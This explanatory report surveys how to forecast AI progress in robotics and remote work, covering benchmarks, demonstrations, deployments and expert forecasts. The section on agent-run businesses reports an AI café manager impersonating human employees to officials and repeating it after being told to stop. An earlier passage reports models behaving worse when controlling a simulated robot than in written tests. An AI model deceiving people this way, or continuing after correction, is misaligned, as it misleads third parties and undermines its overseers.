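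The high correlation between coding scores and robot skill across 21 models was weaker evidence than it looked, because newer models tend to be better at everything, and two skills can rise together without one determining the other. A correlation across the whole range also may not hold among the best models. Playground suspects but can't confirm that developers have begun training models specifically for robots. If so, coding scores predicted robot skill well while it was a by-product of general training, and stopped doing so when companies made it a goal. Anyone who borrows a trend should therefore watch for signs that developers are buying data or hiring in the target field.

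*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models' strengths transfer to robots. It tests models on several robots, including a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot, and varies the control method from direct motor commands to high-level instructions. Forecasters need this kind of comparison because a relation between coding skill and robot skill that holds for high-level instructions may not hold for direct motor commands.

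Good conduct may not carry over from text to robots either. In December 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme reported that Claude models behaved well in written scenarios but much worse when they controlled a simulated robot. Someone who relied on the written tests would have been too optimistic about the robot. The experiments tested behaviour, not skill, so they don't show that coding ability fails to transfer. Behaviour and skill are also hard to separate on a robot, since a model that misreads the scene can do harm by mistake. But the written and robot tests used the same situations, so the results are a more direct warning than a comparison between unrelated benchmarks.

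### Starting from compute, data and the brain

Borrowing a trend still requires some estimate of how far behind the target task is, and a score of zero doesn't provide one. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) proposes reasoning from the resources a task needs instead of extrapolating. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable once AI has some minimal competence, but argues that for tasks AI can't do at all, it leads forecasters to expect slightly better versions of current systems. As an example, he cites a 2016 table of AI's important abilities that left out programming, mathematics and question answering.

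Erdil's starting point is that the human brain proves the tasks are possible. He estimates that the following would be enough to match it on any cognitive task:

- Running the system takes about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, a common estimate for the brain.
- Training it takes about 10²⁴ operations, because a person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds by the age of 30.
- The training data are no more than a person experiences in that time.
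- The learning algorithm is much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit set by the size of the human genome, and an evolutionary search could find it with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit set by thermodynamics.

According to Erdil, developers already had enough computing power and data for most tasks in 2025 and lacked only the algorithm. To estimate when they will find it, he assumes that the total computing the search will need is between what developers have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵ operations, with each tenfold step equally likely. He expects the total used to grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 steps and gives a 20% chance of success. Halving this for doubts about the model leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with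 more computing power.

The essay also predicts that AI will reach human level in science before it does in seeing and moving, especially where it has plenty of data. People have very efficient built-in methods for seeing and moving, but not for science. The prediction has held up well so far. By autumn 2026, AI systems were proving substantial new theorems, while GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug with a real robot.

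The 10% figure is much less convincing than the ordering. It depends almost entirely on the assumed range, whose upper end is a physical limit rather than an estimate of what the search needs. If the range ended at 10³⁶, the same calculation would give 50% before the halving. Starting the range at 10²⁶, the low end of Erdil's estimate of past spending, gives 16%. No evidence supports giving each step equal probability, and the computing power that companies use for training and testing may not resemble an evolutionary search at all.

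The brain is also a weaker guide to robotics than to remote work. A billion seconds is about 280,000 hours of seeing, touching and moving. If each of the 130,000 demonstrations used to train Google's RT-2 lasted half a minute, they came to about 1,100 hours. Robots using language models have since done a lot with few demonstrations, so the missing data may matter less than this gap suggests. But robots also need hands with a sense of touch and motors that stay cool during repeated grasps, and a brain-sized network doesn't supply those.

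Erdil's examples are selective too. He lists extrapolations that failed, but his main example of reasoning from resources is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, which is still in the future. A fair comparison would include resource-based forecasts that turned out wrong.

In March 2025, he named remote work and robotics as fields without good benchmarks. He expected early scores to be very low and warned, correctly, that a linear trend might put success decades or centuries away. The Remote Labor Index began at 2.5% that October, and 13 months later it had reached 41.3%. A forecaster using his method would not have ruled out such a jump, but could not have predicted when it would happen. The method remains useful for tasks still at zero, such as getting laundry to stay in a washing machine, where it supports forecasting a wide range of dates rather than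 a late one.

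## Judging demonstrations, deployments and workplace evidence

For many tasks, forecasters have no benchmark scores to extrapolate and no trend from a similar task to use. They have only company videos, customer announcements or workplace accounts. This evidence is often closer to real work than a benchmark, but the people who publish it choose what to show and rarely count the failures.

### Six questions about a robot demonstration

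The number of attempts matters most, because a short clip may show the only success in 20 tries. Even a perfect record is weak evidence if it covers only a few trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, calculates that a robot with 20 successes in 20 trials could still have a true success rate of only 83%.

Cuts in a demonstration video can hide failures and people resetting the scene, and speeding the video up hides how slow the robot is. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment of robots for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) could give only a rough speed for a robot that put earphones into a case, because the video ran at varying speeds.

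A person may also be steering the robot from elsewhere. In *A skeptic's guide to evaluating viral humanoid robot videos*, Hsu passes on a researcher's advice to assume remote control unless the company or paper explicitly rules it out. According to eWeek's *1st World Humanoid Robot Games*, people were controlling Tesla's Optimus robots at an October 2024 event where the robots seemed to act on their own. A video of a remotely controlled robot still shows that its hands and motors can do the job.

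A robot in a demonstration video may have trained on the same objects it handles there. A robot from Physical Intelligence unlocked a door and a lockbox, but it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain suspect that the company had trained it on those particular locks.

A robot's speed should be compared with that of a person doing the same task. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. A robot that works 20 hours a day makes up for some of the difference, and a household robot can work while its owner is out.

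The last question is whether the skill transfers to new objects, places or tasks. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested this in 30 homes that were new to its robots, with chores such as folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Figure ran the test itself, but it counted only whole tasks as successes, so the result is more informative than most videos. Rivière and Denain think a general household robot would find a large market if it did laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability, which would require odds of success about seven times those in Figure's test.

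### A livestream with 250,000 packages

In May 2026, Figure broadcast its robots picking up packages and placing them on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. Ars Technica's *The Internet can't stop watching Figure AI's humanoid robots handling packages* reports that a planned eight-hour shift turned into a round-the-clock event, with robots taking turns to recharge. By 200 hours, the company had counted about 249,560 packages, according to the technology site Noqta (2026).

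| Question | What is known about the livestream |
|---|---|
| How many attempts, and how many failures? | About 250,000 packages, but no published count of misplaced ones |
| Any cuts or speed-up? | A continuous live broadcast |
| Remote control? | Figure denies it |
| Trained on the same objects? | Unclear, but the same packages came round repeatedly |
| Speed against a person? | 2.83 seconds per package, against 2.79 for a human |
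| Transfer? | Not tested, since the robots worked at Figure's headquarters |

Figure announced the test in advance, and its chief executive warned that something would probably break. The company therefore couldn't quietly discard a bad run, which makes the livestream much stronger evidence than an edited clip.

Figure AI's claim of "zero failures" over the first day of its package-sorting livestream meant only that the line kept running. If a robot got stuck, it reset itself, and another robot could take over from one with a fault. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot had knocked off the belt. Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) reports that Figure did not disclose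 the rate of misplaced packages or the mix of package types.

The test also showed less than the number of packages suggests. An investor said the conveyor was a loop that kept bringing back the same packages, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated when they share a setup or run continuously. If the loop carried 200 different packages and success depended mainly on the package, even a run with no misplaced packages would show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot fails on fewer than 1.5% of new packages of the same kind.

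The speed comparison comes from a ten-hour contest in which an intern handled 12,924 packages and the robots handled 12,732, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. Both averages divide the full ten hours by the number of packages, but the intern took meal and rest breaks. If his breaks totaled an hour, he took about 2.5 seconds per package while working. That figure would be more useful for studying dexterity, while a warehouse manager who pays by the shift would use the intern's overall average of 2.79 seconds.

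### What public competitions add

In a competition, organisers set the date and give rivals the same task, and the audience sees the failures. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in August 2025, robots toppled and collapsed in front of the crowd. AP's *Photos of Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games* (2025) reported that operators often stayed close to hold, lift or steer them.

The World Humanoid Robot Games are held annually, so their results also show a short trend. The winning time in the 1,500 metres fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds in 2025 to 2 minutes 22 seconds in 2026, over a minute faster than the human record, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). The best time in the 100 metres fell from 21.5 seconds to 8.64 seconds.

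The rules complicate these comparisons. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that people controlled the robots that won the 400 and 1,500 metres in 2025. The organisers multiplied autonomous robots' times by 0.8, which gave the 100-metre title to a robot that had crossed the line third. If 21.5 seconds is the adjusted time, the robot took about 27 seconds.

A robot's running ability is also a poor guide to how well it would do most jobs, which need hands more than legs. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday used the phrase "blind gymnast", borrowed from NVIDIA's director of robotics, to describe robots that perform perfect flips but can't adapt to their surroundings.

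The 2026 games also had 21 contests based on practical work. In one, robots had 30 minutes to charge three vehicles and put the connectors back. In another, "many" robots arranged nameplates, printed documents and shredded paper on their own, but the city's report doesn't give the number that failed. If the organizers published attempts, times and human interventions, these contests could become a useful yearly benchmark.

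In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a public challenge of 15 household tasks, from opening a door to hanging up a shirt, and Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these tasks at only about 52%. A task can therefore count as completed even if the robot still fails at it half the time.

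### Epoch AI's five stages

Rivière and Denain place each task on a scale with five stages:

- Early research stage: robots have done only fragments of the task, and nobody has shown the core skills even in a controlled setting.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: most of the necessary skills work fairly reliably in a controlled setting, so a company could consider deployment.
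- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, but only in a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

Each rating applies to a written definition of the task and to whichever robot does it best. A stricter definition can lower the rating even if the robots haven't changed. Cooking, for example, is rated at the lowest stage partly because the definition requires the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

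| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No robot had tried the whole task | Unknown | None shown |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% in a one-hour uncut video | About four times slower than a worker | None shown |
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99%, perhaps 99.9%, according to roboticists | Close to human or faster | Many kinds of item, in a space designed for the robot |

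To count as assembling furniture, a robot must build a model it has not trained on and take at most four times as long as a person. In the closest attempt, at Berkeley, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. Le Fil Robotique's *Le MIRO U à six bras de Midea a fixé les vis* (2026) reports that a six-armed robot from the Chinese appliance maker Midea has since screwed the back panels onto 100,000 washing machines in about three months. That robot does part of an assembly job in production, but it repeats one step and doesn't have to plan the assembly of an unfamiliar wardrobe. The February rating probably still holds, though general models' recent gains on real robot arms make it less certain.

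In the livestream, Figure's robots sorted packages about 1.5% slower than the intern, so the earlier speed comparison, "four times slower than a worker", is out of date. On the livestream's evidence, "validated in lab" was still the right stage, because a pilot deployment requires a real workplace and Figure ran the test at its own headquarters.

Later figures confirm production deployment for unloading boxes, which supports the rating for only part of the warehouse picking task. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). These are company figures, but customers such as DHL and Gap use the robots. The task also includes fragile items such as bags of crisps, which Stretch doesn't handle. Amazon's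 Vulcan arm does, but Rivière and Denain note that it was still officially in beta a year before their assessment.

At 800,000 boxes a week, the difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability is 7,200 failures.

### Reading a deployment announcement

Work already done is better evidence than orders. GXO, a logistics company, bought more Digit humanoids from Agility Robotics in October 2026, according to *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (Koetsier, 2026). The repeat order suggests that the first robots were useful. A month later, GXO agreed to a rollout of up to 1,000 humanoids over four years from Apptronik, a competitor, but the rollout depends on successful trials (*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026). A forecaster should treat the 1,000 as a maximum. Having two suppliers suggests that GXO may still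 be comparing them.

Running hours help show how much a deployed robot works. According to the investment research company Sacra, Figure's previous robot model loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant over 11 months, in more than 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. Sacra also describes daily ten-hour shifts. Working those shifts every weekday for 11 months would take about 2,300 hours, so the robot seems to have run for little more than half that time. BMW's plant has since received 40 of Figure's newer robots, which is a good sign.

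A successful deployment can also be very narrow. Dyna's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. This is strong evidence that the robots can fold simple, uniform towels, but we can infer little from it about how well they would fold a family's laundry.

The delay between a demonstration and a product can be long. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. A robot that puts away towels won't necessarily take 15 years too, because a driving mistake can kill someone and its mistakes are much less dangerous.

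### Testing AI on one's own work

For remote work, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) proposes a quick supplement to benchmarks. A worker picks three tasks they do regularly, spends a short time trying to get AI to do each one, records where it fails, and forecasts when it will succeed. The essay proposes this because AI had already matched professionals on GDPval while its economic effects remained muted. The method is less rigorous and harder to grade than a benchmark, but it lets workers test messier tasks.

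The essay's writer, an Epoch AI employee, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks in February 2026.

| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model | Worked, but with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that rewriting it was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
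| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Success means that the writer would use the result. This is a tougher standard than satisfying a rubric, and it accounts for knowledge of readers and house style that a benchmark's files leave out. It also depends on the taste of one person, who knows the work came from an AI. An hour may also be too little time to get the model's best work. The three tasks were deliberately difficult, so they can't show what share of the job AI could do.

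Publishing probabilities with dates makes the exercise much more useful because others can check the reasoning. For the web interface, the writer assumed that METR's time horizon would reach about one day by the end of 2026 and guessed that the task would take a person several days. By November, METR's figure was about a work week. The same reasoning would now give a considerably higher probability, although a model that succeeds at half of METR's week-long tasks might still fail at this one.

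The last step is to use forecasts about tasks to predict when people will lose their jobs, and the essay expects the predicted dates to be too early. If AI writes better podcast questions than the staff do, the staff will spend their time on follow-up questions during the recording. People often discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them. The writer therefore didn't expect to lose the job in early 2029, the forecast date for AI to be able to do the last of the three tasks.

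Repeating the exercise with the same tasks every few months would show a trend, and including many people from one occupation would make the results more precise. Epoch AI's later trial of 11 workplace tasks was a step in this direction.

### Businesses run by agents

Some experiments hand an entire business to an AI agent. In April 2026, the startup Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona in charge. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human* that people make and serve the coffee. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, handles hiring, contracts and stock. The experiment tests several things that remote-work benchmarks mostly leave out, including conversations with suppliers, changing circumstances and decisions whose effects appear weeks later.

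By mid-May, the café had taken in a little over $5,700, or roughly $200 a day. It had less than $5,000 left from a starting budget of more than $21,000, according to the news agency UNB. A new café normally spends heavily before it earns much, so four weeks of results can't show whether Mona is a worse manager than a person would be.

The café's mistakes are more informative than its financial accounts, because they suggest that an AI that can write a good email may still be unfit to run a business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports excess stock and badly timed orders. More seriously, Mona, the AI running the café, impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department because it expected officials to answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under another employee's name.

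Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs is much more positive. He told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real businesses, hire staff and pass labour inspections without a human decision-maker. The impersonation episode suggests this claim needs qualifying, since a person stepped in to correct Mona. Andon Labs also employs the workers, pays for the losses and says the café is a controlled test rather than a commercial venture. Publicity may bring in customers who come to see the AI, in which case sales would overstate how well it manages the café.

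A forecaster would learn more from a year-long comparison of ten similar cafés, five with human managers and five with agents. The useful measurements would be profit after setup costs, how often people intervened, and the cost of the agents' mistakes. Until somebody runs one, agent-run businesses show that an agent can keep a small operation going with some human help, but not that it does so profitably.

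### Revenue, delegation, hiring and job cuts

Economic data don't rely on artificial tasks, because they reflect decisions companies make with their own money. However, the data arrive late, and changes in them can have many causes. The lags below are rough judgements based on how quickly companies can change each kind of decision.

| Signal | Likely lag behind capability | What else could cause it |
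|---|---|---|
| Revenue from agents | One to six months | Price changes, discounts, more use of ordinary chatbots, or trials that customers later abandon |
| Work actually delegated to AI | Three months to a year | Orders from management to use AI, or tasks that staff delegate and then redo |
| Hiring in exposed occupations | One to two years | Interest rates, earlier over-hiring, offshoring, or expectations about future AI |
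| Job cuts attributed to AI | One to three years, but sometimes before the capability exists | Falling demand, or a wish to impress investors |

During 2026, the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index doubled every two to five months. At that pace, an economic signal that lags by a year reflects systems whose odds of success were between 1/64 and 1/5 of today's.

Revenue is the fastest of the four signals, since a customer can subscribe in a day. It reflects what customers expect as well as what they get, so renewals are better evidence than first purchases. Companies also tend to sell agents and chatbots in one subscription, which makes it hard to tell which product customers are paying for.

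Delegated work is the closest of the four to what a capability forecast predicts. The best measure would be the share of finished work that staff accepted from an AI without redoing it. OpenAI's figures on agents in its own research come fairly close to this, but few employers have staff as skilled at using AI.

Hiring figures need a comparison group. If a company hires fewer junior programmers and also fewer warehouse staff, a weak economy is a more likely cause than AI. A fall concentrated in occupations exposed to AI is better evidence of AI's effect, particularly if it appears in companies that adopted AI and not in their competitors. Even then, a manager may have stopped hiring because of what AI might do next year rather than what it can do now.

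Counts of job cuts attributed to AI depend on what companies choose to say. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) cites the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026. The count may be too low, because it includes only companies that named AI as the reason, or too high, because companies may blame AI rather than admit to falling sales. The dashboard leaves out new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work.

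AI completing whole projects seems an unlikely explanation for these cuts, because the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.2% for most of that half-year. Some companies probably cut jobs in areas where AI was already strong, such as writing, which the index mostly leaves out. Others may have used AI to speed up the remaining staff, or cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do. The count is therefore poor evidence of what AI could do at the time.

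The absence of economic effects is even weaker evidence. If AI learned to do a job three months ago, the chance of seeing no effect on employment yet might be 95%, compared with 99% if it still could not do the job. Seeing no effect should therefore barely change a forecaster's estimate of whether AI can do the job.

### Combining evidence that conflicts

Suppose a forecaster in late May 2026 wanted to estimate whether Figure's robots were ready to take over a sorting station in a working warehouse. "Ready" means placing at least 99% of unfamiliar packages correctly for a full shift, within 10% of human speed and without remote control. The livestream and the contest with the intern are encouraging, but Howard saw the robots make mistakes.

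The forecaster starts with a probability from before the livestream. Given the February assessment, with its 95% accuracy and slow speed, 10% is a reasonable guess, which means odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if the robots are ready, divided by the chance of seeing it if they are not. To avoid counting the same information twice, the forecaster has to estimate each chance as if the earlier evidence were already known:

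final odds = starting odds × factor₁ × factor₂ (given 1) × factor₃ (given 1 and 2)

| Evidence | Chance if ready | Chance if not ready | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of sorting at about 2.9 seconds per package | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Near-tie with the intern, given the livestream | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Howard sees misplaced packages, given both | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |

The contest gets a factor of only 1.2 because it involved the same company's robots doing the same task in the same week as the livestream, which had already shown their approximate speed. Without the livestream, the contest would perhaps have deserved a factor of 4.

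Howard's observation is weaker evidence than it might seem, for a different reason. A viewer would expect to see some mistakes whether or not the robots met the 99% standard. At 2.9 seconds per package, the robots handled about 1,240 an hour, so they could misplace about 12 an hour and still meet the standard.

Multiplying the factors gives final odds of 1/9 × 4 × 1.2 × 0.67, or about 0.36, which is a probability of 26%. Treating the contest as independent evidence, with a factor of 4 instead of 1.2, would have given 54%, while ignoring it would have given 23%. The main danger here is therefore double counting, and the exact size of the contest's small factor matters little.

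The starting probability matters more. With the same evidence, a forecaster who started at 5% would end at 14%, and one who started at 20% would end at 44%. A sensible forecaster would report a range of roughly 15% to 45% along with the 26%.

Counting the misplaced packages in the broadcast would easily remove some of this uncertainty. Two hours of it contain nearly 2,500 packages, so the robots would misplace about 25 if they were right 99% of the time and about 125 if they were right 95% of the time. The count could replace the guess in the table's last row with a measurement, though only for the packages on that loop.

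## Collecting expert forecasts and writing questions that can be settled

The package-sorting forecast started from one person's guess of 10%. Forecasters need such guesses when a task has no benchmark, and for questions about prices, customers or regulation, which benchmarks don't cover. Asking many people usually gives a better starting point than asking one, provided they all answer the same question and someone can later check who was right.

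### Who gets asked

The cheapest method is a single survey. The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI progress, asked people to predict benchmark scores and other figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the 421 responses. Most respondents came through the newsletter and the social network X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. People who follow AI less closely would probably have predicted slower progress.

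The same people answer a panel's questions repeatedly, so a change in the average shows that people have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. If they measured variation as variance, an interval that represents the whole panel has to be about 1.4 times (√2) as wide as a typical expert's.

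Prediction platforms let anyone make a forecast and change it at any time. On Manifold, people forecast by betting play money. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* copies a LEAP question, for which experts forecast 18%, up from 4% in 2025. The bets imply a median between 20% and 25%, assuming the catch-all answer "Other" means more than half of all hours. But the market is tiny, so a few people could have set that figure.

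The Metaculus question *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* covers the automation of physical work through its effect on jobs. It compares future US employment in these occupations with 2025, and 35 people have made forecasts. Official statistics will settle it, which is a great advantage, but the number of movers also depends on how many people move house. Public forecasts of the Remote Labor Index are hard to find, although a question about its best score would be easy to settle.

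Small expert groups can study a question for months and publish their reasoning in detail. But their members share data and talk to each other, so agreement among six of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among six experts who worked independently.

### Forecasts for remote work

LEAP's most relevant question covers every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives answers collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The question defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

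- In each of these occupations, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Experts and superforecasters predicted whether and when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

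It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying by the 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (Combining medians in this way is approximate.)

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on November 10 that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

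Their main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, and a true figure near 1.3 would weaken the case considerably.

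The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the forecast for full automation of coding back by about three to five years. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The August update changed little (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). People who respond to evidence can be expected to revise their forecasts often, but these revisions also suggest that the next one could be large.

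Different definitions explain only part of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. LEAP requires a product on sale, a cost limit and agreement from a majority of the panel, which all make its date later. But the AI Futures Project sets a higher standard of ability, since it requires AI to beat top experts rather than reach the 90th percentile. The six months between the forecasts also matter, because LEAP's members had not seen METR's report or the models released in autumn.

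A probability of about 10–30% seems defensible for AI that can do virtually all white-collar work by the end of 2027. The panel's dates look too late given what happened in 2026, while the higher forecast relies heavily on one estimate about one company. AI performance on long projects and tasks that require judgment was also still far from complete in November.

### Forecasts for robots

Company leaders make many of the best-known robot forecasts. The head of Neura Robotics says that robots will take every physical task within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the humanoid maker Unitree, thinks truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development is slow, as International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026) reports. Wang's caution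 is more credible because it doesn't help sell robots, and he voiced it soon after Unitree's stock market debut. But neither forecast is defined precisely enough to score. For example, "take every physical task" could mean that robots can do the tasks or that people no longer do them.

These two meanings lead to very different answers. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, which make up 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

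Anthropic also found that each year robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, the work they still can't do would halve in about 34 years. Both figures describe what happens if old trends continue, but general language models have only just begun to control robots well. The 40-year figure is therefore more useful as a warning about cost than as a median forecast.

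### How earlier predictions turned out

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) plots published predictions of household or general-purpose robots against the year each was made. Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that many of these forecasts have so far been too optimistic, though some dates on their chart have not yet arrived. One was from a Wall Street analyst, quoted in TIME in 1983, who thought personal robots would need another decade to find a real market. Another was from South Korea's information minister, who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

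The collection probably exaggerates how wrong informed people were, because newspapers are more likely to print bold predictions than cautious ones. The wording is also ambiguous. If a robot vacuum cleaner counts, the Korean minister was less wrong than he seems, although "every household" was still false.

Forecasts of software benchmarks have been much more accurate. The AI Digest survey included four benchmarks scored in percentages. The last column shows the odds of success that AI reached divided by the odds in the median forecast.

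| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual odds ÷ forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| OSWorld, computer chores | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores on the last two to 24% and 71.7% while the survey was open. The typical (root-mean-square) error across the four was 0.65 in log-odds, close to the allowance of 0.7 suggested earlier for changes in a test. Forecasting a published score also involves predicting whether anyone will publish it, and forecasters did worst on Cybench partly because some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

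The respondents were less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was too low because it used an old number for OpenAI. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right starting figure, many respondents' assumed growth rates would have led to at most about $19 billion.

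Forecasters underestimated software progress by more in 2026. LEAP's experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. In November, METR put the 50% horizon at about a 40-hour work week. The 80% horizon is usually about a fifth as long, so if that ratio still holds, it reached eight hours within about half a year of the forecast.

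The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Together with the time horizons, this result suggests that the panel's dates were too late, though on its own it is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040.

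Software forecasts have also erred by overestimating progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in.

The software examples are mostly scores over a year or so, while the robot examples are products in people's homes over a decade or more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that software always arrives early and robots always arrive late. A product needs low prices, safety, repairs and willing customers as well as ability. The missed dates justify pushing back forecasts of when households will own useful robots, but they are a poor reason to expect low scores next year on robot benchmarks, where GPT-6.2 Astra recently doubled its predecessor's result within two months. For software scores, the record justifies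 a wide interval with somewhat more room above the trend than below it, at least while progress is as fast as it was in 2026.

### What a question has to specify

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, recommends milestones that are clear, indicate real economic impact, directly measure the thing of interest and can't be met by a trick. As an example of a trick, it describes a 1984 book whose only attraction was that a computer program called Racter had written it. A question about when an AI would first write a book would have been settled decades before AI could write a good one.

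Definitions can also change over time if nobody writes them down. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) grades dated predictions he made in 2018 about subjects such as self-driving cars. He notes that "flying cars" used to mean vehicles that could both drive and fly. The term now covers electric helicopters without wheels, so Brooks has to explain which kind he was predicting.

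The claim that robots will do household chores by 2028 has most of these problems. It doesn't specify the chores, the homes, the price or how often the robot may fail. Even the date is unclear, because "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year. If the odds of success double every five months, a robot that succeeds 20% of the time at the start of the year will succeed 57% of the time at the end.

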